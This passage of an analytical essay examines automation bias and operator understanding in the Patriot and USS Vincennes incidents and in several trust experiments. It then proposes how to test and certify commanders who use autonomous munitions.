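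| Readying a launcher in automatic mode made it fire | Changed the mode first, or given a different order |

The two kinds of IFF should have backed each other up, but the Tornado's encrypted set had a fault and the battery couldn't use the unencrypted kind. The battery also had to reach its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring unit, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture. The Ministry of Defence calls this operating "autonomously", which here means only that the battery was working largely alone.

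Knowing how often IFF fails could still have helped the crew. According to the Defense Science Board, encrypted IFF performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. If, for illustration, it failed on 5 per cent of friendly aircraft, a missing reply would be 20 times as likely from a hostile missile as from a friendly aircraft, because a missile never replies. If there were also 4,000 friendly aircraft for each missile, the odds would still be 200 to one that an object that didn't reply was friendly. The odds would be even only if the object's flight path were 200 times as likely for a missile as for a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. The criteria were so broad that the crew had little reason to assume that it was.

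According to Hawley's 2007 report, several operational tests before the war showed that the Patriot could misclassify tracks, but the Army never added this information to operator training or standing procedures. Crews went on believing that the system wouldn't confuse aircraft with missiles.

How much the crew could have done with that fact depends on how long they had to decide. The British board gives about a minute, while Hawley gives less than 10 seconds for the same engagement, though they may be measuring different intervals. A minute is enough to wait to see whether a track changes, but in 10 seconds a crew can do little more than they have practised.

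### Hawley's case for expertise

Hawley has worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, and he led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the 2003 losses. His conclusions are the main challenge to the view that functional understanding is enough.

He argues that automation changes the operator's job from controlling a weapon to supervising it and stepping in when something goes wrong. That mostly happens in unusual situations, which drills don't cover. The Army's own board criticised Patriot training for its "rote drills" and considered the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Like the software, a crew that knows only drills copes well with familiar situations and badly with strange ones.

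According to Hawley, operators often need to understand in depth how an automated system works, and how its algorithms determine what it does, to intervene properly. They can acquire this knowledge only through long practice on difficult cases, and the Army made that harder by moving people to other jobs before they became proficient. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that, according to an Army briefing, training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and operators had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air.

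Boredom makes supervision harder still. The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". During the quiet hours, the system keeps being right, and operators gradually stop checking it.

The later tests are Hawley's best evidence. After 2003 the Army accepted that the system could be wrong and taught trainees to question its classifications. But similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events didn't follow the script. In a 2006 test, the unit had completed its training events without reaching the required level of performance. So knowing that a weapon makes mistakes doesn't seem to be enough for crews.

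Even so, most of what these crews lacked was functional understanding, meaning knowledge of what the weapon does. Someone could have told them that a descending aircraft can look like an anti-radiation missile, that the classification may change if they wait, and that a ready launcher in automatic mode will fire. They could have used all three facts without reading the code. An engineering course would not have taught them to recognise a false alarm within a minute, and it would have taken time away from practice on difficult cases.

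On this reading, Hawley shows that functional understanding requires skill as well as factual knowledge. An operator who can recite that the system sometimes confuses aircraft with missiles may still fail to notice when it does. This is a serious objection to relying on a briefing card, but not a reason to teach every operator how the software works.

The interference that led to the loss of the F/A-18 is a harder case for this reply. If nobody had seen radar interference produce a false missile track, nobody could have listed it on a card, and only someone with technical understanding might have suspected it. A battalion should therefore be able to consult such a person. But that person would have had to raise the suspicion before the war, because there was hardly time for a consultation once the track appeared.

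Hawley's evidence has limits too. He warned about automated air defence in a 1992 paper, so the warning wasn't based on hindsight, but he has no comparison between crews with deep expertise and crews with good functional training. He also thinks it's unreasonable in many respects to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If so, deeper expertise won't solve the whole problem, and militaries also need to restrict when they use automatic mode. He still accepts that mode for mass missile attacks, which could overwhelm crews who had to approve each shot.

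### The USS Vincennes

The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made nearly the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an airliner but the crew rejected the identification. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a narrower claim. Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and replying with an ordinary air-traffic code, but the crew had to identify it. Sailors reported that it was descending towards the ship, and one associated it with a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used.

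The second error may have come from misunderstanding the equipment. To read an aircraft's code, an operator placed a marker on the screen over the area he wanted to interrogate, and the marker didn't move with the aircraft. Investigators thought the operator may have left it over the airport, where it could have picked up the reply of a military aircraft on the ground. If so, he needed to remember that the marker stayed where he put it, but he didn't need to know how Aegis processed the signal.

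Better knowledge of Aegis would probably not have fixed the other problems. The inquiry put much of the blame on stress and the crew's expectation of an attack, which led them to misread the information they had. The display also made it harder to tell whether the aircraft was climbing, because the crew had to compare successive altitude figures. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes and the Patriot losses, among other cases, to argue that flaws in how militaries buy and develop software contribute to such accidents.

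Users need to know which outputs are reliable in which conditions, and what else they can check. The Patriot crew, for example, needed to know that the radar could follow an object accurately while the computer classified it wrongly. Teaching users to distrust the computer would be a mistake, because although more distrust might have saved the Tornado, the crew of the Vincennes needed to trust their data more.

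### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured automation bias directly in the largest experiment with a military task. It tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn ran the survey in 2022, before AI chatbots became common, and published the final article in 2024.

Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then got advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Each participant did five practice rounds and ten real ones.

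People changed 23 per cent of their answers after getting advice. Horowitz and Kahn expected the rate to depend on a person's AI background, which they measured by knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. They estimate that, after advice from an AI, people with the least background changed 20 per cent of their answers, those with a moderate background 25 per cent and those with the most 16 per cent. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding.

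The fall at the top is less certain than it looks, because the 16 per cent seems to be an estimate for a perfect score, which nobody achieved. The published equation gives about 19 per cent for the highest actual score, almost the same as for people with the least background. Only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the sample included few real experts.

Changing an answer can also correct an error. Among participants who had done badly in the practice rounds, those with the least AI background went from a wrong answer to a right one in about half of their changes, while those with the most did so in nearly 70 per cent. AI background may therefore have helped weaker participants choose when to take advice. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to learn about AI, so participants with more background may have differed in other ways.

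Skill at the task also affected how often participants changed their answers after advice from an AI. Those who got every practice round wrong changed more than 25 per cent of their answers, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised the rate by less than 2 percentage points.

If the rise in the middle is real, a short general course on AI could make officers rely on it more. The new American curriculum for national-security staff could have this effect if it stops at the basics. The study doesn't show what would happen if a course taught officers how a particular weapon fails.

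### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Score for AI knowledge, from 0 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Changed answer, adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
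| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed answer, AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer, human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |

Elsewhere the paper gives rates about twice as high for both groups, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, so the difference between the groups is more reliable than the rates. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in the advice was better calibrated and suggest that military education and experience with AI may be the reason.

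The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, which could have made them less dependent on advice. In the earlier survey, people changed their answers after AI advice about 1.5 percentage points less often for each additional practice question they had answered correctly. The cadets averaged 1.25 more correct answers out of five than the public, which would account for about 2 points of the 9-point gap between the two groups' rates (14 and 23 per cent). Women changed their answers slightly more often in the earlier survey, so the smaller share of women among the cadets might account for another point.

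That leaves most of the gap unexplained. Military training may be responsible, but so may the way the academy selects students, or the three years between the surveys, when many people started using AI. The researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to the training and acknowledge that they can't prove it caused the difference.

The most relevant result for weapons is that the cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as extensively tested "under these conditions", while the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. It made little difference to the cadets whether the adviser was a human or an AI. A commander should respond to a test record as the cadets did. Doing so did not help the cadets in the experiment, because the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random, regardless of how they had described the testing.

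Recent experiments with civilians also suggest that information about a system's reliability is useful. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports three experiments, with 20 to 30 participants each, in which people relied on wrong AI advice more often when their trust was high. The correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.78, but the researchers first grouped the answers by level of trust, which usually makes a correlation look stronger than it is for individuals. People with low trust more often rejected good advice, as the Vincennes crew rejected good data. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants relied on an AI more appropriately when they could see how confident it was, but written explanations made little difference.

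### From an operator's screen to a commander's decision

None of these experiments tested the kind of knowledge that the Patriot crews lacked. Participants learned whether an adviser had been tested, but not which aircraft it tended to misidentify. Researchers could tell one group of soldiers about a system's particular mistakes, teach another group how its software works, and compare how many false alarms each group catches. Until someone does this, the claim that functional understanding protects against errors rests mainly on accident reports and on reasoning about what the users needed.

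Accident reports can show that a particular misunderstanding is possible, but not how common it is. Investigators studied the Patriot and the Vincennes so closely because people had died, and nobody has a comparable record of the times when crews rightly overruled or trusted a system. The experiments do include such a comparison, but their participants made ten quick decisions in a survey, without spending weeks at a console where almost nothing happened or having reason to fear that a missile was about to kill them. A long record of success may make the bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more such errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

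Some of these misunderstandings could be harder to prevent in newer weapons that use machine learning. An engineer could have read the Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, seen that they were too broad and tightened them. A recogniser trained on data has no such written criteria, so its developers may discover that it mistakes a descending aircraft for a missile only if they test it on descending aircraft.

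The operators in these cases and experiments were also judging a particular object. A commander who launches a loitering munition that nobody can recall has no chance to accept or reject each target. For him, automation bias would mean accepting a low match rate before launch without asking which vehicles the testers used. He might also make the equivalent of the Vincennes crew's mistake by dismissing a good test report because he already expects the road to be full of tanks.

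Commanders can also misunderstand the limits they rely on to make up for a weapon's mistakes. The standby rule that followed the loss of the Tornado was a sensible precaution, but it worked only while everyone who could lift it knew what the launchers would do next. If a commander relies on a timer or a search box, the operator who can extend it has to know whether the munition will start attacking again as soon as he extends it.

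## How to test whether a commander understands a weapon

A commander who relies on a munition's timer should know what happens if the operator extends it. The quickest way to test this is to ask him, and the question is specific enough that an examiner can check his answer. Asking him only whether he understands the weapon gives poor evidence, because people tend to overrate their understanding of how things work.

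The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described this tendency in 2002, calling it the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned a seven-point scale through examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. Next they answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they had tried to explain.

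The illusion is weaker for knowledge of procedures, stories and facts, which adults judge much more accurately, according to Mills and Keil (2004) in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*. A commander can therefore probably judge fairly well whether he knows the launch procedure. Functional understanding doesn't require him to explain the sensor, but to predict how the munition will react to a generator outside a clinic, he has to reason from what the sensor measures. That seems closer to explaining than to remembering a fact, so he may overestimate how well he can do it.

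A commander may also answer an easier question than the one the examiner meant. In *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, Zemla and Corral (2024) asked 329 students how well they understood the workings of 41 devices. Students who saw pictures of the whole device rated their understanding 5.37 out of 7 on average, while those who saw its internal parts rated theirs 4.22. The researchers think people partly confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how it works inside. A commander could similarly say he understands a munition because he knows how to launch it.

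In other experiments that Zemla and Corral summarise, people thought they understood something better when they heard that scientists understood it. People were also more confident that they could land a plane after watching a video of a pilot landing one, though a professional pilot considered the video useless. A commander who has an expert staff and has watched the manufacturer's film of a munition hitting tanks may feel well informed for similar reasons. An AI assistant that can search the manual might add to this feeling, since *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know whatever they can easily look up.

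Rank probably makes little difference to the illusion of explanatory depth. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) reports three studies with 607 participants, in which power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on this illusion.

### What a rating of 7 means

Militaries use self-ratings. The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) is a nine-item questionnaire from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the Pentagon. Porter and Fealing (2022) give its wording in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*. Five items are about the system's performance. In the other four, users rate whether they understand what the system should do, its limitations, its capabilities and how it executes tasks.

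A commander can strongly agree that he understands the munition's limitations without having to name any. Two commanders could both circle 7 even if one knows that the munition attacks moving lorries and the other thinks it ignores them. Researchers have shown that the scale can detect differences in trust among military users, but this doesn't show that users with high understanding scores know more.

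Porter and Fealing checked whether people's understanding scores matched what they did. They recruited 294 people online to sort pictures of bullets and empty casings with help from a simulated AI, which was right either 90 or 60 per cent of the time. In the last part, participants decided whether to let the AI sort four pictures at once, with penalties of 1 to 100 points for a mistake. Their understanding scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with how their reliance on the AI changed as the penalty rose.

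This is weaker evidence against the scale than it looks. The experiment didn't test what participants knew about the AI. The correlation also combined data from both versions of the AI. Good understanding should have made people rely more on the accurate version and less on the poor one, so the two effects could have cancelled out.

More worryingly, people who used the poor version rated their understanding lower after working with it than before. They had presumably learned something by watching it fail, so the lower rating may partly reflect disappointment. Or they may have realized that they couldn't tell when it would fail, in which case the second rating was more accurate. It isn't possible to tell which explanation is right from the ratings alone.

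The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says testers need a more comprehensive evaluation of how people and autonomous systems work together than users' opinions can provide. It also acknowledges that the department's measures for this are not yet comprehensive or mature.

### Facts on paper

A written test checks what a commander knows instead of relying on his own opinion of it. The examiner takes questions from the weapon's test report and manual, such as whether the munition attacks lorries that have just been driven or what it does when it loses its satellite signal. The answers are quick to mark, and two examiners will usually agree on the marks.

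Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a commander knows, because some guesses will be right. With four options per question, a commander who knows half the answers and guesses the rest will score 62.5 per cent on average. A better test is to have the commander list, without notes, everything in a given place that might set off the weapon. The examiner can then count the omissions and wrong additions.

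If the pass mark is 16 out of 20, a commander can pass with a dangerous misunderstanding, such as the false belief that the munition ignores lorries. The examiner should therefore treat a few questions as critical and send anyone who gets one of them wrong back for more training, whatever their total score.

The main weakness of written tests is that a person can know a fact and fail to use it. An officer may correctly write that the munition attacks moving lorries, then send it down a road on market day without considering that lorries carry goods to the market.

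### Twenty scenes

A prediction test resembles what a commander does before an attack. The examiner shows him a scene, for example an infrared picture with the time of day, the weather and the munition's height, and asks whether the weapon will fire. Staff get the right answer by running the weapon's software on the same scene. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when the system performs outside its expected range. It doesn't set a passing score for users.

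Suppose a commander sees 20 scenes, and the weapon fires in 10 of them. He predicts 9 of these firings and misses one. Of the other 10 scenes, he wrongly expects the weapon to fire in 3 (false alarms) and is right about 7. His accuracy is (9 + 7) / 20, or 80 per cent.

That figure is only a rough estimate of his accuracy on all scenes of this kind. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 58 to 92 per cent. (If many commanders took such tests, about 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the commander's true accuracy.) The lower end is little better than guessing at random between two answers.

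Accuracy also depends on the mix of scenes. If the weapon fired in 18 of the 20, someone who always expected it to fire would score 90 per cent without knowing anything about it. Psychologists deal with this by calculating sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime". They assume that each scene gives the commander a weaker or stronger impression that the weapon will fire, and that he answers yes when the impression passes some threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between his average impression in the firing scenes and in the others, measured in standard deviations:

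d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of firings he foresaw, here 0.9. The false-alarm rate is the share of the other scenes in which he wrongly expected fire, here 0.3. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.3) is −0.52. His d′ is therefore 1.28 + 0.52, or about 1.8. A d′ of 0 would mean he couldn't tell the two kinds of scene apart. Someone with a d′ of 1.8 who had no bias towards either answer would get about 82 per cent of answers right. With only 10 scenes of each kind, his d′ is uncertain too, with a rough 95 per cent interval of 0.5 to 3.1.

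Neither figure shows which kind of mistake a commander makes:

| | Commander in the example | A more optimistic commander | Someone who always expects fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed firings, out of 10 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| False alarms, out of 10 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| d′ | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |

(The formula breaks down at rates of exactly 0 or 100 per cent, so examiners adjust such rates slightly, which gives 0 in the last column.)

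The first two commanders have the same accuracy and the same sensitivity, but the weapon would surprise the second one three times as often. In a missed firing, the weapon strikes something the commander thought it would not attack. If that was a bus, people have died in an attack he believed was safe. After a false alarm, he usually loses only an opportunity, because he avoids the road or chooses another weapon. If a missed firing is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the first commander's mistakes are as bad as 23 false alarms and the second's are as bad as 61.

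How bad a mistake is also depends on what was in the scene. An unforeseen strike on an enemy tank does no harm, but a commander who wrongly expects the munition to stop that tank may leave a platoon undefended. Examiners should therefore report mistakes about civilian and military objects separately. They can't just count the firings a commander failed to predict, because the person in the last column has none.

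Twenty scenes are too few to certify a commander. If the pass mark is 16, a commander who would judge only 65 per cent of such scenes correctly has a 12 per cent chance of passing, or 31 per cent if he can try three times. The test gives an even less precise estimate of how often he fails to foresee a firing. One miss in 10 firings is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 2 to 40 per cent. If he had foreseen all 10, the upper bound would still be 26 per cent, by the same formula used for trials in which the weapon has no failures.

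To show with 95 per cent confidence that he can foresee more than 95 per cent of a weapon's firings, a commander would have to foresee 59 out of 59 in a test. Adding 59 scenes in which the weapon would not fire, and allowing half a minute for each scene, would make the test about an hour long, and a military could spare the time. The scenes have to differ in ways that matter, since 59 pictures of the same lorry would mostly test whether he knows one fact.

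### Stopping the simulation

Testers can use the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), developed by the engineer Mica Endsley, to check whether an operator keeps track of an attack as it develops. Still scenes can't show this. Endsley divides situation awareness into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next.

The operator runs a simulated mission. At moments he can't predict, the examiner freezes the simulation, blanks the screens and asks him where the munition is, which vehicles it has classified as military, and what it will strike if nobody intervenes. The examiner compares his answers with the simulator's record, resumes the mission, and later calculates the percentage of correct answers at each level.

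Questions about what will happen next are the best test of whether the operator understands the weapon, because he can't answer them without some idea of the target profile. Someone who watches the screen closely could do well on questions at the other two levels without knowing what will trigger a strike.

SAGAT has more evidence behind it than most methods, though this evidence is about situation awareness in general, not about understanding weapons. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance, but an examiner can't tell from that association what score is good enough. An older review by Salmon and colleagues, *Situation awareness measurement*, concluded that nobody had yet produced a valid and reliable measure for command-and-control settings. *Scientific Measurement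 of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) still found no single standard method in operational testing, even though programmes commonly require systems to maintain or improve users' awareness.

Examiners can't pause a real operation to ask questions. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for a substitute by recording brain activity while people did a complex monitoring task. They had usable data from fewer than 30 participants for each of two recording techniques. Even if such recordings eventually show when an operator has lost track of events, they are unlikely to reveal that he mistakenly thinks the munition ignores lorries.

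A commander who launches a munition that nobody can recall has no screen to watch, so the examiner could instead interrupt the planning, take away the documents and ask what the munition will be doing 40 minutes after launch. The US Department of Defense guidebook recommends measuring how well people perceive and comprehend a situation and project what will happen next. But where no human supervises the system, it focuses the tests on whether the machine works reliably within the commander's intent. An operator has little to do in such cases, but the commander's understanding matters even more.

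### Explaining a plan aloud

The examiner can also ask the commander to talk through a planned attack, explaining why he chose this weapon and this road, what else the weapon might strike, and what would make him cancel. The examiner marks the answers against a checklist written beforehand and asks follow-up questions, such as whether it would matter if the lorries had been parked all night.

This can expose a wrong mental model (a user's working picture of how the system behaves) that a prediction test would miss. A commander may correctly predict that the munition will strike a moving lorry because he thinks it attacks anything large. He would also expect it to strike lorries that had been parked overnight, though in the earlier trials it reacted to only one in ten of those.

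Trying to explain how something works also makes people less overconfident, but an examiner can't score a commander by how much his confidence drops. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers and colleagues (2023) found that trying to explain one thing also makes people less sure that they understand unrelated things. A commander might therefore become less sure of his knowledge of the munition after failing to explain how a zip works, so the examiner has to mark what he says about the weapon.

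An oral test favors fluent speakers, and a captain may hesitate to fail a colonel. Two examiners could mark a recording of it separately, and if they often disagreed, the checklist would probably be too vague. The full test is slow, but a short version takes almost no time. After any briefing, the commander can say in his own words what the weapon is likely to strike and why, and the planner can correct him.

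### Planted faults

Training staff can plant a fault in an exercise, such as a false position fed to the munition, a cut link or a software version that reacts to buses. They then record whether the user notices, how long he takes and what he does about it. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent unintended results. The rote drills that Patriot crews practised before 2003 couldn't have shown whether the crews could do this.

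Some exercises must include no weapon fault, or crews will learn to stop the weapon every time. Even so, crews expect trouble in an exercise, while a real fault may come after weeks of normal operation. Exercises are also expensive, so each crew faces only a few faults. If a crew catches 4 out of 5, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 38 to 96 per cent.

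If a commander can't call the munition back after launch, the staff should test him by planting a fault in the briefing. They could give him a test report that covers only lorries that had stood overnight, or a traffic count from before people began to flee a nearby town, and see whether he asks about it. They could also give the match rates to the planner and the traffic count to the intelligence officer, and see whether anyone combines the two before the launch. This second exercise would test the whole staff, including how well they share what they know.

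### Certificates that expire

A certificate records that a person or crew has passed such tests. It should name the weapon, the software version, the role and the kind of place, and have an expiry date, because people forget what they don't practise. A software update that changes what the weapon reacts to should invalidate a commander's certificate, even if he passed last week. A crew's certificate should also lapse when the only member who knew about the lorries leaves.

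The Department of Defense guidebook describes a similar system for machines, called task-based certification. Testers certify an autonomous system for a limited set of tasks and add others as it matures, much as people earn qualifications in stages. A military could link a weapon's certificate to those of its commanders. If a munition were approved only for open desert, its commanders would need to pass only desert scenes, and both the munition and its commanders would have to qualify again before anyone used it near a town.

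American guidance seems to be moving towards regular testing of users. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), an earlier guidebook, describes testing for calibrated trust, or trust that matches a system's reliability, as critical. The September guidebook lists continuous assessment of operators' proficiency among its methods, but notes that the tools for human performance standards are still in development. These documents are mainly about whether a system suits its intended users. If trained users can't predict what a weapon will do, testers might reasonably blame the weapon or its manual, and retraining the users might not help.

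These tests are sensible, but no published study appears to have checked whether commanders who do well on any of them make fewer mistakes with autonomous weapons. A military could find out by giving 60 commanders a prediction test, having them plan attacks in a large exercise, and comparing their scores with the number of strikes they failed to foresee. Until someone does this, militaries won't know how much safer a certified commander's attacks will be.

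### A minimum specification

The following minimum standard is a proposal that combines the methods above, not an existing rule.

| The user should be able to | How to test it | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|
| Name likely false matches | List from memory what else in a given place might set off the weapon | The list includes every object that the testers marked as critical |
| Predict behaviour in unfamiliar scenes | Judge about 120 new scenes, half of them firings, with plenty of civilian objects | Very few missed firings at civilian objects, without expecting fire everywhere |
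| Set suitable limits | Choose the hours, area and number of strikes for a mission | The forecast risk stays below the level that the approving authority has set |
| State what is unknown | Read a test report with gaps and answer questions, some of which have no known answer | The user finds the gaps that matter and doesn't guess |
| Decline an unsuitable mission | Judge ten missions, some of them unsuitable | The user refuses all the unsuitable ones and accepts most of the others |

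The third test could reuse the road described earlier, where a commander who accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false match can let the munition search for about 6 minutes. The examiner then mentions that all the vehicles are lorries that have been driving for hours. This lowers the limit to about 21 seconds, so the commander should pick another weapon.

The last test should include some missions that suit the weapon, because otherwise a commander could avoid every dangerous mistake by refusing every mission. It is also the hardest test to make realistic, since exercises usually reward people for acting. The order to attack should come from a real superior who wants the mission to go ahead.

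An operator who only supervises may not need to set limits, but he should take the prediction test in the time he would have at his console. A commander who will have an hour to plan doesn't need to answer in ten seconds.

The test doesn't require any knowledge of the software, although such knowledge might help. If engineers who know the design did much better on the unfamiliar scenes than commanders with only functional training, this would be good evidence that commanders need some of what the engineers know.

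### Who sets the pass mark

The officials who approved the weapon are better placed than the manufacturer or the commander's unit to decide how many mistakes are acceptable, because they have already judged which risks are acceptable and where. The manufacturer would like its customers to pass, and so would a unit that is short of qualified commanders. People from outside the unit should run the test.

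Panels that set pass marks for professional exams often use the Angoff method. Each expert estimates the chance that a barely competent candidate would answer each question correctly, and the average of these estimates becomes the pass mark. The method would be difficult to use for a weapon that entered service six months ago, because nobody has much experience of what a barely competent user knows.

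A strict pass mark also fails some good commanders. If commanders must predict all 59 firings correctly, one who gets only 1 per cent of firings wrong will fail 45 per cent of the time. If the test uses 93 firings and allows one error, the same commander passes 76 per cent of the time, and the test is just as hard for someone who gets 5 per cent wrong. The fairer test takes longer, so a military that needs commanders quickly may prefer to lower the mark. Keeping the mark and restricting where those who fail may use the weapon, for example to the open sea, would be safer.

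### Whether the answer key is right

The prediction test compares a commander's predictions with the weapon's actual behaviour, so the testers need to know what that behaviour is. They can find out reliably for recorded images by running the software on them. But the software may respond differently to a simulated or compressed picture of a lorry than to a real lorry.

If the staff write the answer key from old test reports, the key will repeat any gaps in those tests. Suppose the testers used only lorries that had stood overnight. The key will then give "no fire" for almost every lorry. A commander who learned from the same report will get full marks but be wrong about lorries on the road, because the test only measured whether he agrees with the testers. To avoid this, the staff need fresh recordings, preferably from the area where the unit will fight. The Department of Defense manual already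 requires testers of AI models to have an independent set of data that the developers never see, including examples unlike the training data. Commanders could take their tests on scenes from such a set.

Some scenes have no single right answer. The munition fires at a moving lorry in about nine encounters out of ten, so a commander who expects it to fire will sometimes be wrong even if he understands the weapon. The examiner can ask for a probability instead and use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting fire as 1 and no fire as 0. Lower scores are better. For this lorry, a commander who always answers 90 per cent will average 0.09, one who answers 100 per cent will average 0.10, and one who answers 50 per cent will average 0.25. The difference between the first two is so small that the examiner would need a great many scenes to tell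 an accurate commander from an overconfident one.

Retraining can make the test's answer key out of date. The Department of Defense manual says that developers who train a model several times on the same data may get a different model each time. After an update, the staff should run both the old and new versions on all their scenes. The scenes where the versions differ would make a good refresher test, because a commander who knew the old version would now be wrong about them.

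Once a test affects careers, instructors will teach people to pass it. That is fine for the list of critical false matches, which everyone ought to know by heart, but it defeats the purpose of the prediction test, which has to use unfamiliar scenes. If each candidate gets 120 scenes at random from a pool of 1,000, ten candidates who compare notes will together have seen about 72 per cent of the pool. The staff therefore have to keep adding scenes and retiring old ones. They could base a new scene on every real strike that surprised someone.

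### Testing in the middle of a war

A unit that receives new software on Monday and flies on Wednesday may not have an hour to test each commander. A test of 20 scenes takes ten minutes and can reveal a particular false belief, though it can't show how often the commander will be wrong. For example, if five of the scenes show moving lorries that the munition would attack, a commander who thinks it ignores lorries will probably get all five wrong. Short tests should therefore concentrate on the mistakes that would do the most harm in the unit's sector.

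Exhaustion is harder to allow for. The Department of Defense guidebook says tests should account for stress, workload and fatigue, but acknowledges that its methods assume people respond predictably, which may not be true under stress. A score from a quiet classroom is probably close to the best a commander can do, and he may do much worse after three nights without sleep. The staff could roughly estimate the difference by giving him another 20 scenes at the end of a night exercise.

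If there is no time even for the short test, an officer who has already passed the full test could set the limits on time, area and strikes. The commander would still decide whether to attack, but only after repeating back what the weapon is likely to hit and what would change that forecast.
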